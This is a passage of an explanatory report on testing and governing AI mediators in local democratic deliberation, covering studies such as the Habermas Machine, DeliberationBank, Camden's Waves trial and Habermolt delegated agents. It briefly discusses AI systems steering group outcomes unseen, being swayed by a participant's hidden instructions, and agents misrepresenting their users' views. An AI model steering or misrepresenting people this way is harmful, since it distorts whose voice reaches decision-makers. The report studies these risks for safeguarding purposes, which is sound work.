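It also rests entirely on impressions. If the shopkeeper accepts a machine-written line saying he can see how much the clinic matters to the pensioner, she may feel understood even if he doesn't understand her position. Asking him to explain it would show whether he does. The polite rewordings were also the most popular, making up 40% of those accepted, so a town that used such an assistant would need to watch for the norm of calm argument.

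### A task with a right answer

Agreement is easier to judge when the group's decision can be right or wrong. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, every member saw four facts that the whole group saw and two that no other member saw. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

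In two-thirds of the groups, a GPT-5 facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. It had only the facts about the candidates that members mentioned. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33%). They did so in 26 of the 46 groups where the facilitator wrote to everyone (57%), and in the same number where it wrote privately to each member.

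This is the strongest evidence so far that a current model can improve a group's decision as well as its mood. Its weakness is that a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may come from members going along with a colleague who had worked out the answer. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which could differ from 1.7 by chance, but they did just as well as groups with a shared one. Members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without.

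The bus question has no correct answer, but it involves facts that only one person knows. The care worker may be the only one who knows how many of the sixty people need a full hour, and the student the only one who knows that her evening class has no daytime alternative. A tester can give each participant one such fact and count how many of the facts appear in the group statement.

Without a check of this kind, an observer can learn little from a group's agreement. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment where AI agents joined groups as ordinary members. It warns that when agents make up a large share of a group, its consensus may look from outside like one that people reached without them.

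### Minority influence in small groups

To test whether the Habermas Machine was fair to minorities, Tessler and colleagues measured how far each group statement leaned towards each side. Software turned every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers drew a line through these numbers from "agree" to "disagree" and placed each opinion and each statement on it. They then estimated the minority's weight, w, in this formula:

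statement's position = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first drafts was also 0.29. In the revised statements its weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than its share of the group. According to the researchers, this happens because first drafts appeal to the majority, so the minority criticises them and the revision moves towards the minority's view. In the bus group, where the minority is 40%, a proportional statement would sit two-fifths of the way from the buses to home care.

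This method shows only which side a text leans towards. A promise to stop the buses at eight would be placed somewhat towards home care even if it left out everything the woman had said about nights with her father. The measure is also noisy, since the positions of people's texts on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with their own ratings of the issue.

The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to compare the machine's statements with those of the human mediators. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view. These statements came from the trial without critiques, so the comparison did not cover the stage at which minorities gained extra weight. The machine therefore seems to represent minorities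 about as well as an amateur mediator does at first, and to give their views more weight once they can object.

### Minority opinions in large consultations

Results from larger collections of opinions are less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents a dataset called DeliberationBank. To build it, researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for policymakers to use. The researchers trained a judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models.

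The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and compared how well the summaries represented minority opinions and the rest. They identified minority opinions both by asking people whether their opinion differed from most Americans' and by having software pick out unusual opinions. By both definitions, the summaries generally represented minority opinions less well. The largest gap, for people who considered themselves a minority on tariffs, was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale. The other gaps were about 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1.

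The size of the minority doesn't explain the gap, because equally large sets of randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap. The two definitions also picked out almost entirely different people, so a tester using only one would miss most of the people the other identified.

Some of the gap may come from the judge model, which might be less likely to recognise an unusual or hesitant opinion in a summary. A lower score also isn't necessarily unfair, because a summary that gives each opinion space in proportion to its support will say less about rare reasons than common ones. In an experiment with different definitions of fairness, *WARP* (2026) told an AI judge to treat an answer as misleading if it gave equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority. A town that had promised minorities a minimum amount of space would need almost the opposite instruction, so a town has to choose its definition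 of fairness before it starts testing.

### Why both findings can hold

The tests of the Habermas Machine and those in DeliberationBank differed in several ways, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The Habermas Machine combined about five opinions, while the general-purpose models in DeliberationBank had to fit up to a thousand into one summary. Developers built the Habermas Machine to win the approval of everyone in a group. Dissenters could criticise its drafts, and it gave minority views no more weight than their share of the group until they had. The people whose opinions the general-purpose models summarised had no chance to object.

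The trials of the Habermas Machine measured which side a text leaned towards, while the later study measured whether a text captured an individual's opinion. The promise to stop the buses at eight, for example, would do well on one measure and badly on the other.

A mediator that is fair to five residents may therefore not be fair to a thousand. In their later review, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in two further stages. People could check the statement at every stage. But a view with one supporter at each table could be dropped at any of the three stages, and the proposal still needs testing.

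The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) shows how to test at this scale. The tool finds the main themes in consultation responses and marks which responses mention each one. The department has used it on 200,000 responses. When tested on questions that people had already analysed independently, the tool found about 75% of their themes. In live consultations, where staff corrected the tool's list of themes, it had found 90% of the final themes. The second figure may be higher partly because staff accepted themes they had been shown, so the first is safer to rely on. At that rate, a summary of a bus consultation could miss one theme in four unless a person reviewed it.

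The Department for Transport also compared the tool with people. Where two human analyses existed, the tool generally agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible standard, because political opinions have no single correct analysis. The tool was about equally accurate for every demographic group the department examined. But Computer Weekly notes that the evaluation itself warned that language models may do worse on responses in poor English or slang. Demographic averages can hide this problem, because most people in a group may write standard English.

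### AI judges and simulated participants

Language models are less expensive than human raters, but their ratings agree only partly with people's. In DeliberationBank, the correlation between general-purpose models' ratings and human ratings of the same summaries never rose above 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. The specially trained judge reached about 0.48.

Newer models may be better at this. After Liu and colleagues adjusted a 2026 model's instructions to match human judgements, its agreement with people was 0.70 on a scale that corrects for chance. But the model was choosing between two facilitator actions, which is a different task from deciding whether a summary represents someone. A town could reasonably use an AI judge to sort through thousands of drafts if people checked a random sample of its decisions.

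Simulated participants are a worse shortcut. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites a comparison of 54 models with people who had taken part in 24 real deliberations. Each was scored on whether those who agree on the underlying considerations also agree on what to do. People averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18. Many of the models did about as well as people overall, but 23 consistently did worse. None of the models had read the discussions. A mediator that works well with simulated participants might still fail with a real pensioner and care worker.

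### Dissent from people with less power

The care worker is outnumbered, and because the town pays her wages, she may have more to lose than the others by speaking up. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI can help someone in this position. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four, each with one junior and three seniors assigned at random. The seniors would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior a bolder one.

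Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own arguments against the majority's view. In the other half, it did the same, and the junior could send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel.

| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
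| Felt safe to disagree, out of 7 | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised, out of 7 | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process, out of 7 | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel made juniors feel less safe, although it was meant to protect them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior then had to watch the group dismiss her argument, which she couldn't defend as her own. Counterarguments that the AI came up with itself worked better, apparently because the junior was no longer the only one who disagreed. But groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

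Each of the two AI conditions had only twelve juniors, so the size of these effects is very uncertain, and the increase in typing may be due to chance. The hierarchy was also role play, and the AI was GPT-4o, now an old model. Still, the result suggests a danger for mediators that pass on points anonymously. The care worker's claim that nobody can wash, dress and feed a frail person in thirty-six minutes is convincing because she does the job, so if the mediator posts the claim as its own, the others lose their best reason to believe it.

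Lee and colleagues would have misjudged both designs if they had collected only one kind of evidence. The private channel looks successful if judged only by how much people typed. The satisfaction scores make the counterarguments look successful too, but most groups still did what the seniors wanted.

### A test plan

A town should therefore set separate thresholds for outcomes, process and impressions before anyone sees the results. The numbers below are judgement calls. "Without it" means groups that discuss the same question with no mediator. The town should assign groups at random and, if it could realistically hire a human facilitator, add a third set of groups that have one.

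| What to test | How | The mediator fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: understanding | Participants explain an opponent's main reason, and the opponent marks the explanation out of ten | The average mark is no higher than without it |
| Outcome: shared knowledge | Each participant receives one relevant fact that nobody else has | Fewer of the facts come up in the discussion or group statement than without it |
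| Outcome: steering | Groups divide the £80,000 between buses and home care | The average division differs by more than £2,400 from groups without it, and reviewers can't trace the difference to reasons participants gave |
| Outcome: absent people | Ten people who receive care or are waiting for it read the statement | More than one finds an important effect on them missing or wrong |
| Process: even-handedness | The mediator drafts statements for 100 invented discussions, half of them copies of the others with the two options swapped | Readers judge that more than 60 of the drafts favour the same option |
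| Process: equal credibility | The mediator summarises 200 points, each as a calm argument, an angry complaint and a story in dialect | Complaints or stories survive at least 10 percentage points less often than calm arguments |
| Process: minority views | People compare the drafts with the original opinions before seeing any AI analysis | Any draft omits a view that two of five participants hold, or more than 5% of drafts break the town's rule on space |
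| Impressions: safety | Participants say privately how safe they felt to disagree, out of seven | Dissenters' average is more than half a point lower than without it |
| Impressions: satisfaction | Participants rate the discussion privately, out of seven | The average rating from each group's least satisfied member is lower than without it |

The £2,400 limit is 3% of the money, and both facilitators in the charity study would have exceeded it. A mediator with no lean would produce a split more uneven than 60 to 40 by chance less than one time in twenty. The last row uses the least satisfied member because a group average can hide one unhappy person. Liu and colleagues instead measured how much ratings differed within each group. They found that their learned rules narrowed the differences, though ratings also converge when everyone is equally dissatisfied.

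A mediator should have to pass every row. High satisfaction should not make up for a failure on steering or minority views, because residents can't easily see either failure from inside one discussion.

The live tests need many groups. Córdova and colleagues had 46 in each condition and could still only estimate that each kind of facilitator multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 1.15 and 6.28. A test of that size could easily miss a £2,400 shift, so a result with no significant difference would not count as a pass. Few towns could recruit enough people alone, but several that use the same product could share a live test. The tests with invented discussions and reworded points need only a few readers, and each town could repeat them whenever its supplier changed the model.

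## Deciding where a mediator may be used and who answers for it

Even if a mediator passes every test in that plan, the town still has to decide which meetings to use it in. A mediator might help neighbours understand one another's views about the bus but be unsuitable for writing the recommendation that councillors vote on.

### The case for keeping language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, examined projects that gave language models one of four jobs: summarising, combining opinions into a statement, standing in for individual voters, or facilitating. They judged each job by six democratic values. Three matter in themselves: citizens' equal standing, their control over the people who act for them, and the chance to take part in political life. The other three matter for their results: peaceful compromise between opposed interests,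 people changing their minds by meeting others, and better decisions.

Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Democracy has to let people with opposed interests and values live together, so those who lose a decision need a reason to accept it.
2. A procedure gives them that reason only if it is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with constitutional protection for minorities meets this standard.
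3. Language models do not. Nobody can inspect how a model got from five opinions to one statement, a second run may produce a different statement, and nobody can guarantee that the model's own bias or a participant's hidden instructions had no effect.
4. Some parts of politics are valuable only if citizens do them in person. The student cannot develop civic virtues by having software take part for her.
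5. Language models should therefore stay well clear of formal democratic decisions.

Lazar and Manuali are much more hopeful about using models in what they call the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. Models could simplify council papers, translate for people who struggle with the national language, and reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism. Models could also support forums where citizens find out what others value, as long as the forums aren't presented as settling anything. Lazar and Manuali accept model-written summaries of public consultations in principle, once someone has worked out what a good summary is and how to test for it. They would hold a model to a higher standard than a civil servant, because a town can hold an official to account for a bad summary, and different officials' biases tend to cancel out.

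The third premise applies less strongly to a whole system than to a model on its own. Participants in the Habermas Machine rank the drafts themselves, so the care worker could check that she lost the vote fairly. But she could not check why the system offered her those drafts rather than others, so the premise still applies to a large part of the process.

Some of their complaints about accuracy concern the models of 2023 and 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of those mistakes. But the second and fourth premises would hold even if a model never made one. Greater accuracy also wouldn't answer their suspicion that almost any method would look good in the experiments, where participants mostly discussed questions that did not affect them directly, with little pressure from parties or interest groups. The pensioner would be directly affected, since she may lose her way of getting to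 the clinic.

### Where the two papers really differ

Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI to support deliberation at scale, seem at first to agree. They propose four principles for democratic AI:

- It should preserve people's ability to reflect and choose without manipulation.
- It should encourage mutual respect.
- It should give everyone an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard.
- It should add to what citizens do and never do it for them.

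They also endorse Lazar and Manuali's rule that language models should stay at arm's length from formal decisions. They say their proposal follows this rule because the AI would support the discussion while people reach the conclusions.

The two papers set different limits on mediators, though. Enríquez and colleagues separate deliberating from deciding, so a mediator may help the five residents deliberate as long as the residents and the council make the decision. Lazar and Manuali caution against using language models to facilitate democratic deliberation, and they count officially sanctioned deliberation as part of the formal sphere. The council asked for the bus recommendation, so the meeting belongs to that sphere and their caution applies to it, although they admit that the boundary isn't sharp.

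This disagreement depends partly on two questions of fact, one of which is why so few people deliberate. Lazar and Manuali think most voters are unwilling to spend the time, so cheap facilitators would change little. Enríquez and colleagues put more weight on obstacles that software might reduce, such as technical language, too much information, and false beliefs about how extreme the other side is.

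The other question is whether people have to meet in person. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people make concessions mainly when they are face to face and feel answerable to one another. Enríquez and colleagues accept that meeting in person is the gold standard, but argue that it cannot reach whole populations and that well-designed online meetings can produce comparable results. They add that people online may pay less attention to a speaker's status. Neither side claims to have proved its case. Enríquez and colleagues describe their position as a view of how AI should be designed, and say the evidence comes from carefully designed settings.

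Deliberating and deciding seem easier to keep separate for the bus meeting, but only if the council makes the decision itself. A busy council could adopt the group statement without discussion, and the mediator's wording would then become policy. Councillors should therefore receive the residents' own contributions along with the statement, and debate the question in public before they vote.

### What people lose when they don't meet

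Even a purely advisory mediator might deprive residents of some benefits of disagreeing face to face. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes this objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine, and he denies that this would be deliberation. When people disagree in person, their emotional reactions help others see which values are at stake, and they may come to trust and respect one another. They lose this opportunity if a system removes the friction between them.

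Sætra points out that the Habermas Machine's developers did not measure whether participants' attitudes to one another changed. The shopkeeper and the care worker might approve the same sentence without thinking any better of each other. He also worries that people who regard a machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, uses Habermas's terms to explain the loss. When the care worker says that thirty-six minutes is too short, she claims that this is true, that it is right to say so, and that she means it, and the others can challenge her on each point. A chatbot produces similar sentences without any experience of the world or place in the community. It can influence the residents, but they cannot hold it to what it says as they can one another. This explanation applies best to a mediator that offers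 its own arguments. If the mediator only passes on the care worker's claim under her name, she can still defend it.

The objection is strong against designs that keep people apart but much weaker against AI that helps them talk to each other, such as the assistant that Argyle and colleagues tested in chats about gun laws.

### The Waves trial in Camden

A trial in the London borough of Camden partly tests both claims about contact. It used a method called Waves, which the think tank Demos designed with several partners and money from Google's charitable arm. Waves alternates between collecting brief contributions from many people and having a small panel deliberate. Camden used it to discuss adult social care, including the kind of home care the five residents are arguing about. The four phases below come from Camden Council's official account, *Who Cares?* (2026).

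| Phase | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. September to October 2025 | Over 1,200 residents | Short written answers on Remesh, a survey platform | 2,235 priorities, grouped into ten themes |
| 2. November to December 2025 | 41 of the 50 people invited, drawn by lot from phase 1 to reflect the borough | Briefings on Zoom and audio-only discussions on a platform called PSi | A ranking of the themes and 71 ideas for action |
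| 3. January to February 2026 | Over 550 residents | Comments on a summary, again on Remesh | Questions for the panel to consider |
| 4. February to March 2026 | 30 of the 41 | Zoom only | A list of what residents expect from government, the council, care workers, communities and individuals |

The method did widen participation, since 59% of phase 1 participants had never taken part in a council decision before. The delivery budget was £31,500, or about £21 for each of the roughly 1,500 people involved, excluding staff time and evaluation. But much of the reach came from ordinary outreach. The council advertised on bus shelters, asked community groups to spread the word and offered a £1,000 prize draw. *We Care* (2026), a Camden Council report to its cabinet, concludes that technology does not guarantee scale by itself. This gives Lazar and Manuali some support, since the council still had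 to persuade people to take part.

The AI tools did less well. Remesh has an algorithm that predicts how people would vote on ideas they haven't seen, but Camden Council did not use its results because the supplier had not resolved some technical queries. PSi was supposed to let small groups run their own discussions. The council found it "not fit for our purpose", because the groups still needed some human facilitation and staff had to check the AI's analysis by hand. Participants discussed only some of the 71 ideas, in ten-minute rounds, and the council now describes the resulting ranking as premature. Hardly anyone used a third tool, a chatbot that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents.

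People's experience of one another was more encouraging. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, one of the organisers reports that participants bonded, and that starting with cameras on was crucial because people could then remember each other in the audio-only rooms. Several participants said they would have preferred to see each other throughout. When groups ran themselves, some sat in silence at first, and one participant noticed two people who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. Even so, between 83% and 93% of participants in these sessions agreed they'd had opportunities to share their views.

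By the last phase, the panel was using an ordinary video call with human facilitators. Each set of expectations won between 83% and 97% support, above the 73% threshold the panel had chosen for consensus. All 30 people felt the process took their views into account, and 83% said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. These figures leave out the 11 people who did not return, and no comparison group discussed care without the Waves method.

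The Camden trial therefore offers some evidence that people can form relationships and change their minds without meeting in person. Some residents could take part only because the meetings were online, while others found the technology a barrier. The trial also supports Sætra's belief that contact matters, and provides very little support for replacing human facilitators with software. Camden Council still prefers in-person or hybrid meetings.

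It also kept the results advisory. The July 2026 report asked the cabinet to note residents' expectations and use them in future strategy, but did not ask for a formal decision on them.

The second Waves pilot concerns a more formal decision. The district has to plan for about 12,000 new homes by 2045, as well as jobs, green spaces and services, according to South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire*. A second round of large-scale engagement ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026, with small discussions to follow. The council says residents' ideas will inform the plan alongside responses to the legally required consultation, expert research and national policy. Keeping the legal consultation is sensible because it gives residents who distrust the new process another way to object. The plan could be a tougher test than Camden's, since people may care a great deal about new homes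 next to their own.

### Who stays away

People who decline to take part because AI is involved don't benefit from a good mediator or a good discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, measured this reluctance in a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six out of twelve tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the six to AI and three to humans. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

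Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, against an average of 3.95, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. The fall in interest is modest, about 15% of the standard deviation of people's answers. But people were especially reluctant to let AI summarise, organise arguments and combine opinions, the jobs researchers consider most promising. They minded AI less as a fact-checker.

The penalty also varied with people's attitudes to AI. The estimated penalty was about 0.56 points for someone who rated the risks of AI two points above average, and 0.04 for someone who rated them two points below, if their other attitudes were average. People who saw large benefits in AI, or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour, showed little or no penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide, and say it doesn't follow familiar ones such as education.

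The respondents were imagining a discussion, and some might have liked the AI after using it, as many participants in the Habermas Machine trials did. Attitudes may also have changed since February 2025 and may differ outside Germany. But people have to decide whether to attend before they know what the mediator is like, so a hypothetical question is quite close to the real choice.

This divide is a question of justice because it affects who gets a say. Suppose a town invites 1,000 people, of whom 600 are comfortable with AI and 400 are wary of it. If 10% of the comfortable group and 5% of the wary group accept, the wary will be 40% of those invited but only 25% of the volunteers. A mediator could then treat every participant equally and still produce an unfair result. This unfairness would be worst at a meeting about rules for the mediator, because the people with the most objections would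 be underrepresented.

An AI mediator may put off people who distrust AI, but other formats can exclude people too. An evening meeting in a town hall excludes a woman who cares for her father, and an online one might let her in. That is a good reason to compare formats by whom they exclude, but it doesn't show that the exclusions cancel out. The usual checks also wouldn't reveal that people who distrust AI had stayed away. Camden compared participants by characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity, and a group could match the population on all of these while containing few such people. A town could ask about attitudes to AI when it recruits, and use the answers to balance the final draw.

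### Delegated deliberation

Some people cannot attend in any format. A town could let AI agents like the ones Anthis and colleagues tested deliberate in their place. This is the hardest case because it could include people whom every other format leaves out, but they would not take part in the discussion themselves.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those that its notes seem to cover. It writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever an agent joins or a user changes something. The user can edit everything, and a weekly email shows her one of the agent's actions that may have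 misrepresented her.

When the researchers analysed the site, it had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. The opinions were suspiciously alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their similarity averaged 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes alone and 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that the model's ideas were filling in for its users' ideas. Lazar and Manuali had already asked whether such agents would be as varied as the people they represent.

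Users rarely correct mistakes. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but correction requires attention, and people delegate so that they don't have to pay attention. When a user does correct her notes, the change affects future discussions but not earlier opinions. Low and colleagues observe that this problem grows as an agent becomes more active.

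Suppose the woman set up her agent in January, when her father could still dress himself. By March he can't, but she hasn't had time to update the agent. It accepts thirty-six-minute visits, four other agents agree, and the council receives a unanimous statement that none of the five residents has read.

Better memory and more frequent interviews might prevent that error, but they would not answer Lazar and Manuali's deeper objection that the woman and the shopkeeper would never meet and so could not change each other's minds. Low and colleagues themselves leave open whether delegated deliberation can change the views of the people it represents. If legitimacy comes from citizens giving reasons to one another, the loser has little reason to accept an agreement reached by the citizens' agents.

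Delegation still has some merit. Elected politicians often represent people poorly too, and Lazar and Manuali think the experiment is worth running. The woman's realistic alternative may be to have no say at all. A town could reasonably accept a text her agent drafted as a written comment, if she approved it for that meeting. The town should not count the agent's ranking as her vote or its agreement as her consent.

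### What a commissioning body should require

Whoever commissions a mediator can write safeguards into the contract. Notice and consent prevent software from handling people's words without their knowledge. Before residents agree to attend, the council should tell them which jobs the AI will do, who supplies it and what will happen to their data. Afterwards, it should tell them what it actually used. Camden Council (2025) promised to "use the power of AI" when it launched its conversation, but then set aside the predicted votes and finished on Zoom. The council explained this openly in its later report, and a town should commit to doing the same.

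Consent means little if anyone who refuses AI mediation has to miss the meeting. A human alternative addresses this and also reduces the divide in who takes part. It could be a table with a human facilitator, with the table's conclusions reaching the council on the same terms as the others. Help with devices is useful to people who lack equipment or confidence, but not to someone who objects to the AI. Camden offered such help through drop-in support in libraries and community centres, and almost nobody used it in phase 3. Enríquez and colleagues similarly want AI assistance to be optional and not the default.

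Letting participants correct the mediator's reading of their views protects them from misrepresentation. Tessler and colleagues would let participants correct its predictions about them, but experience with Habermolt suggests that an edit button is not enough. The mediator should not go on until the care worker has confirmed or changed both its summary of her view and its predictions about her. Any correction should also update drafts that relied on the mistake. Some residents might use this step to exaggerate, so the others should be able to see changes to anyone's stated position. Enríquez and colleagues would also have people check AI-written text and have the system offer several options, because a single recommendation can anchor the discussion.

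To guard against hidden steering, the town should publish the mediator's instructions, its aggregation rule and the version of the model. It should also keep a log of every draft, including rejected ones, and every message the mediator sent. This goes some way towards meeting Lazar and Manuali's demand for transparency, since anyone with the rules and the log could repeat the count and see what the mediator left out, though nobody could tell from the log why the model chose a particular phrase. Publishing the full log could expose the care worker, whose wages the town pays, so the town should show each participant the record of her own contributions and give the complete log only to an auditor.

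An independent audit can find failures that people in a single meeting cannot see, such as a slight bias towards cheaper options in every town that uses the product. The auditor should be able to repeat the tests whenever the model changes and publish the results without the supplier's permission. In Camden, Demos set up an AI ethics board to oversee how it procured and delivered the technology. That is better than no oversight, but an organisation should not appoint the auditor that examines its choices.

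Finally, one organisation has to answer for the mediator, or each one involved can refer complaints to another. In Camden, the council did not procure the partners, decide which technologies to try or act as data controller, the body legally responsible for how personal data are used. Demos selected and managed the tools, and other organisations supplied them. That may suit a trial with outside funding, but a resident whose words were misreported would have had to work out whom to tell. For the bus meeting, the council should answer for the mediator, because it asked for the recommendation and residents can vote it out. It should name one officer with the power to switch the mediator off, withdraw a statement and hold the meeting again with a human facilitator. If the care worker finds that the statement misreports her, a call to that officer should be enough to keep it from the councillors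 until someone has corrected it.
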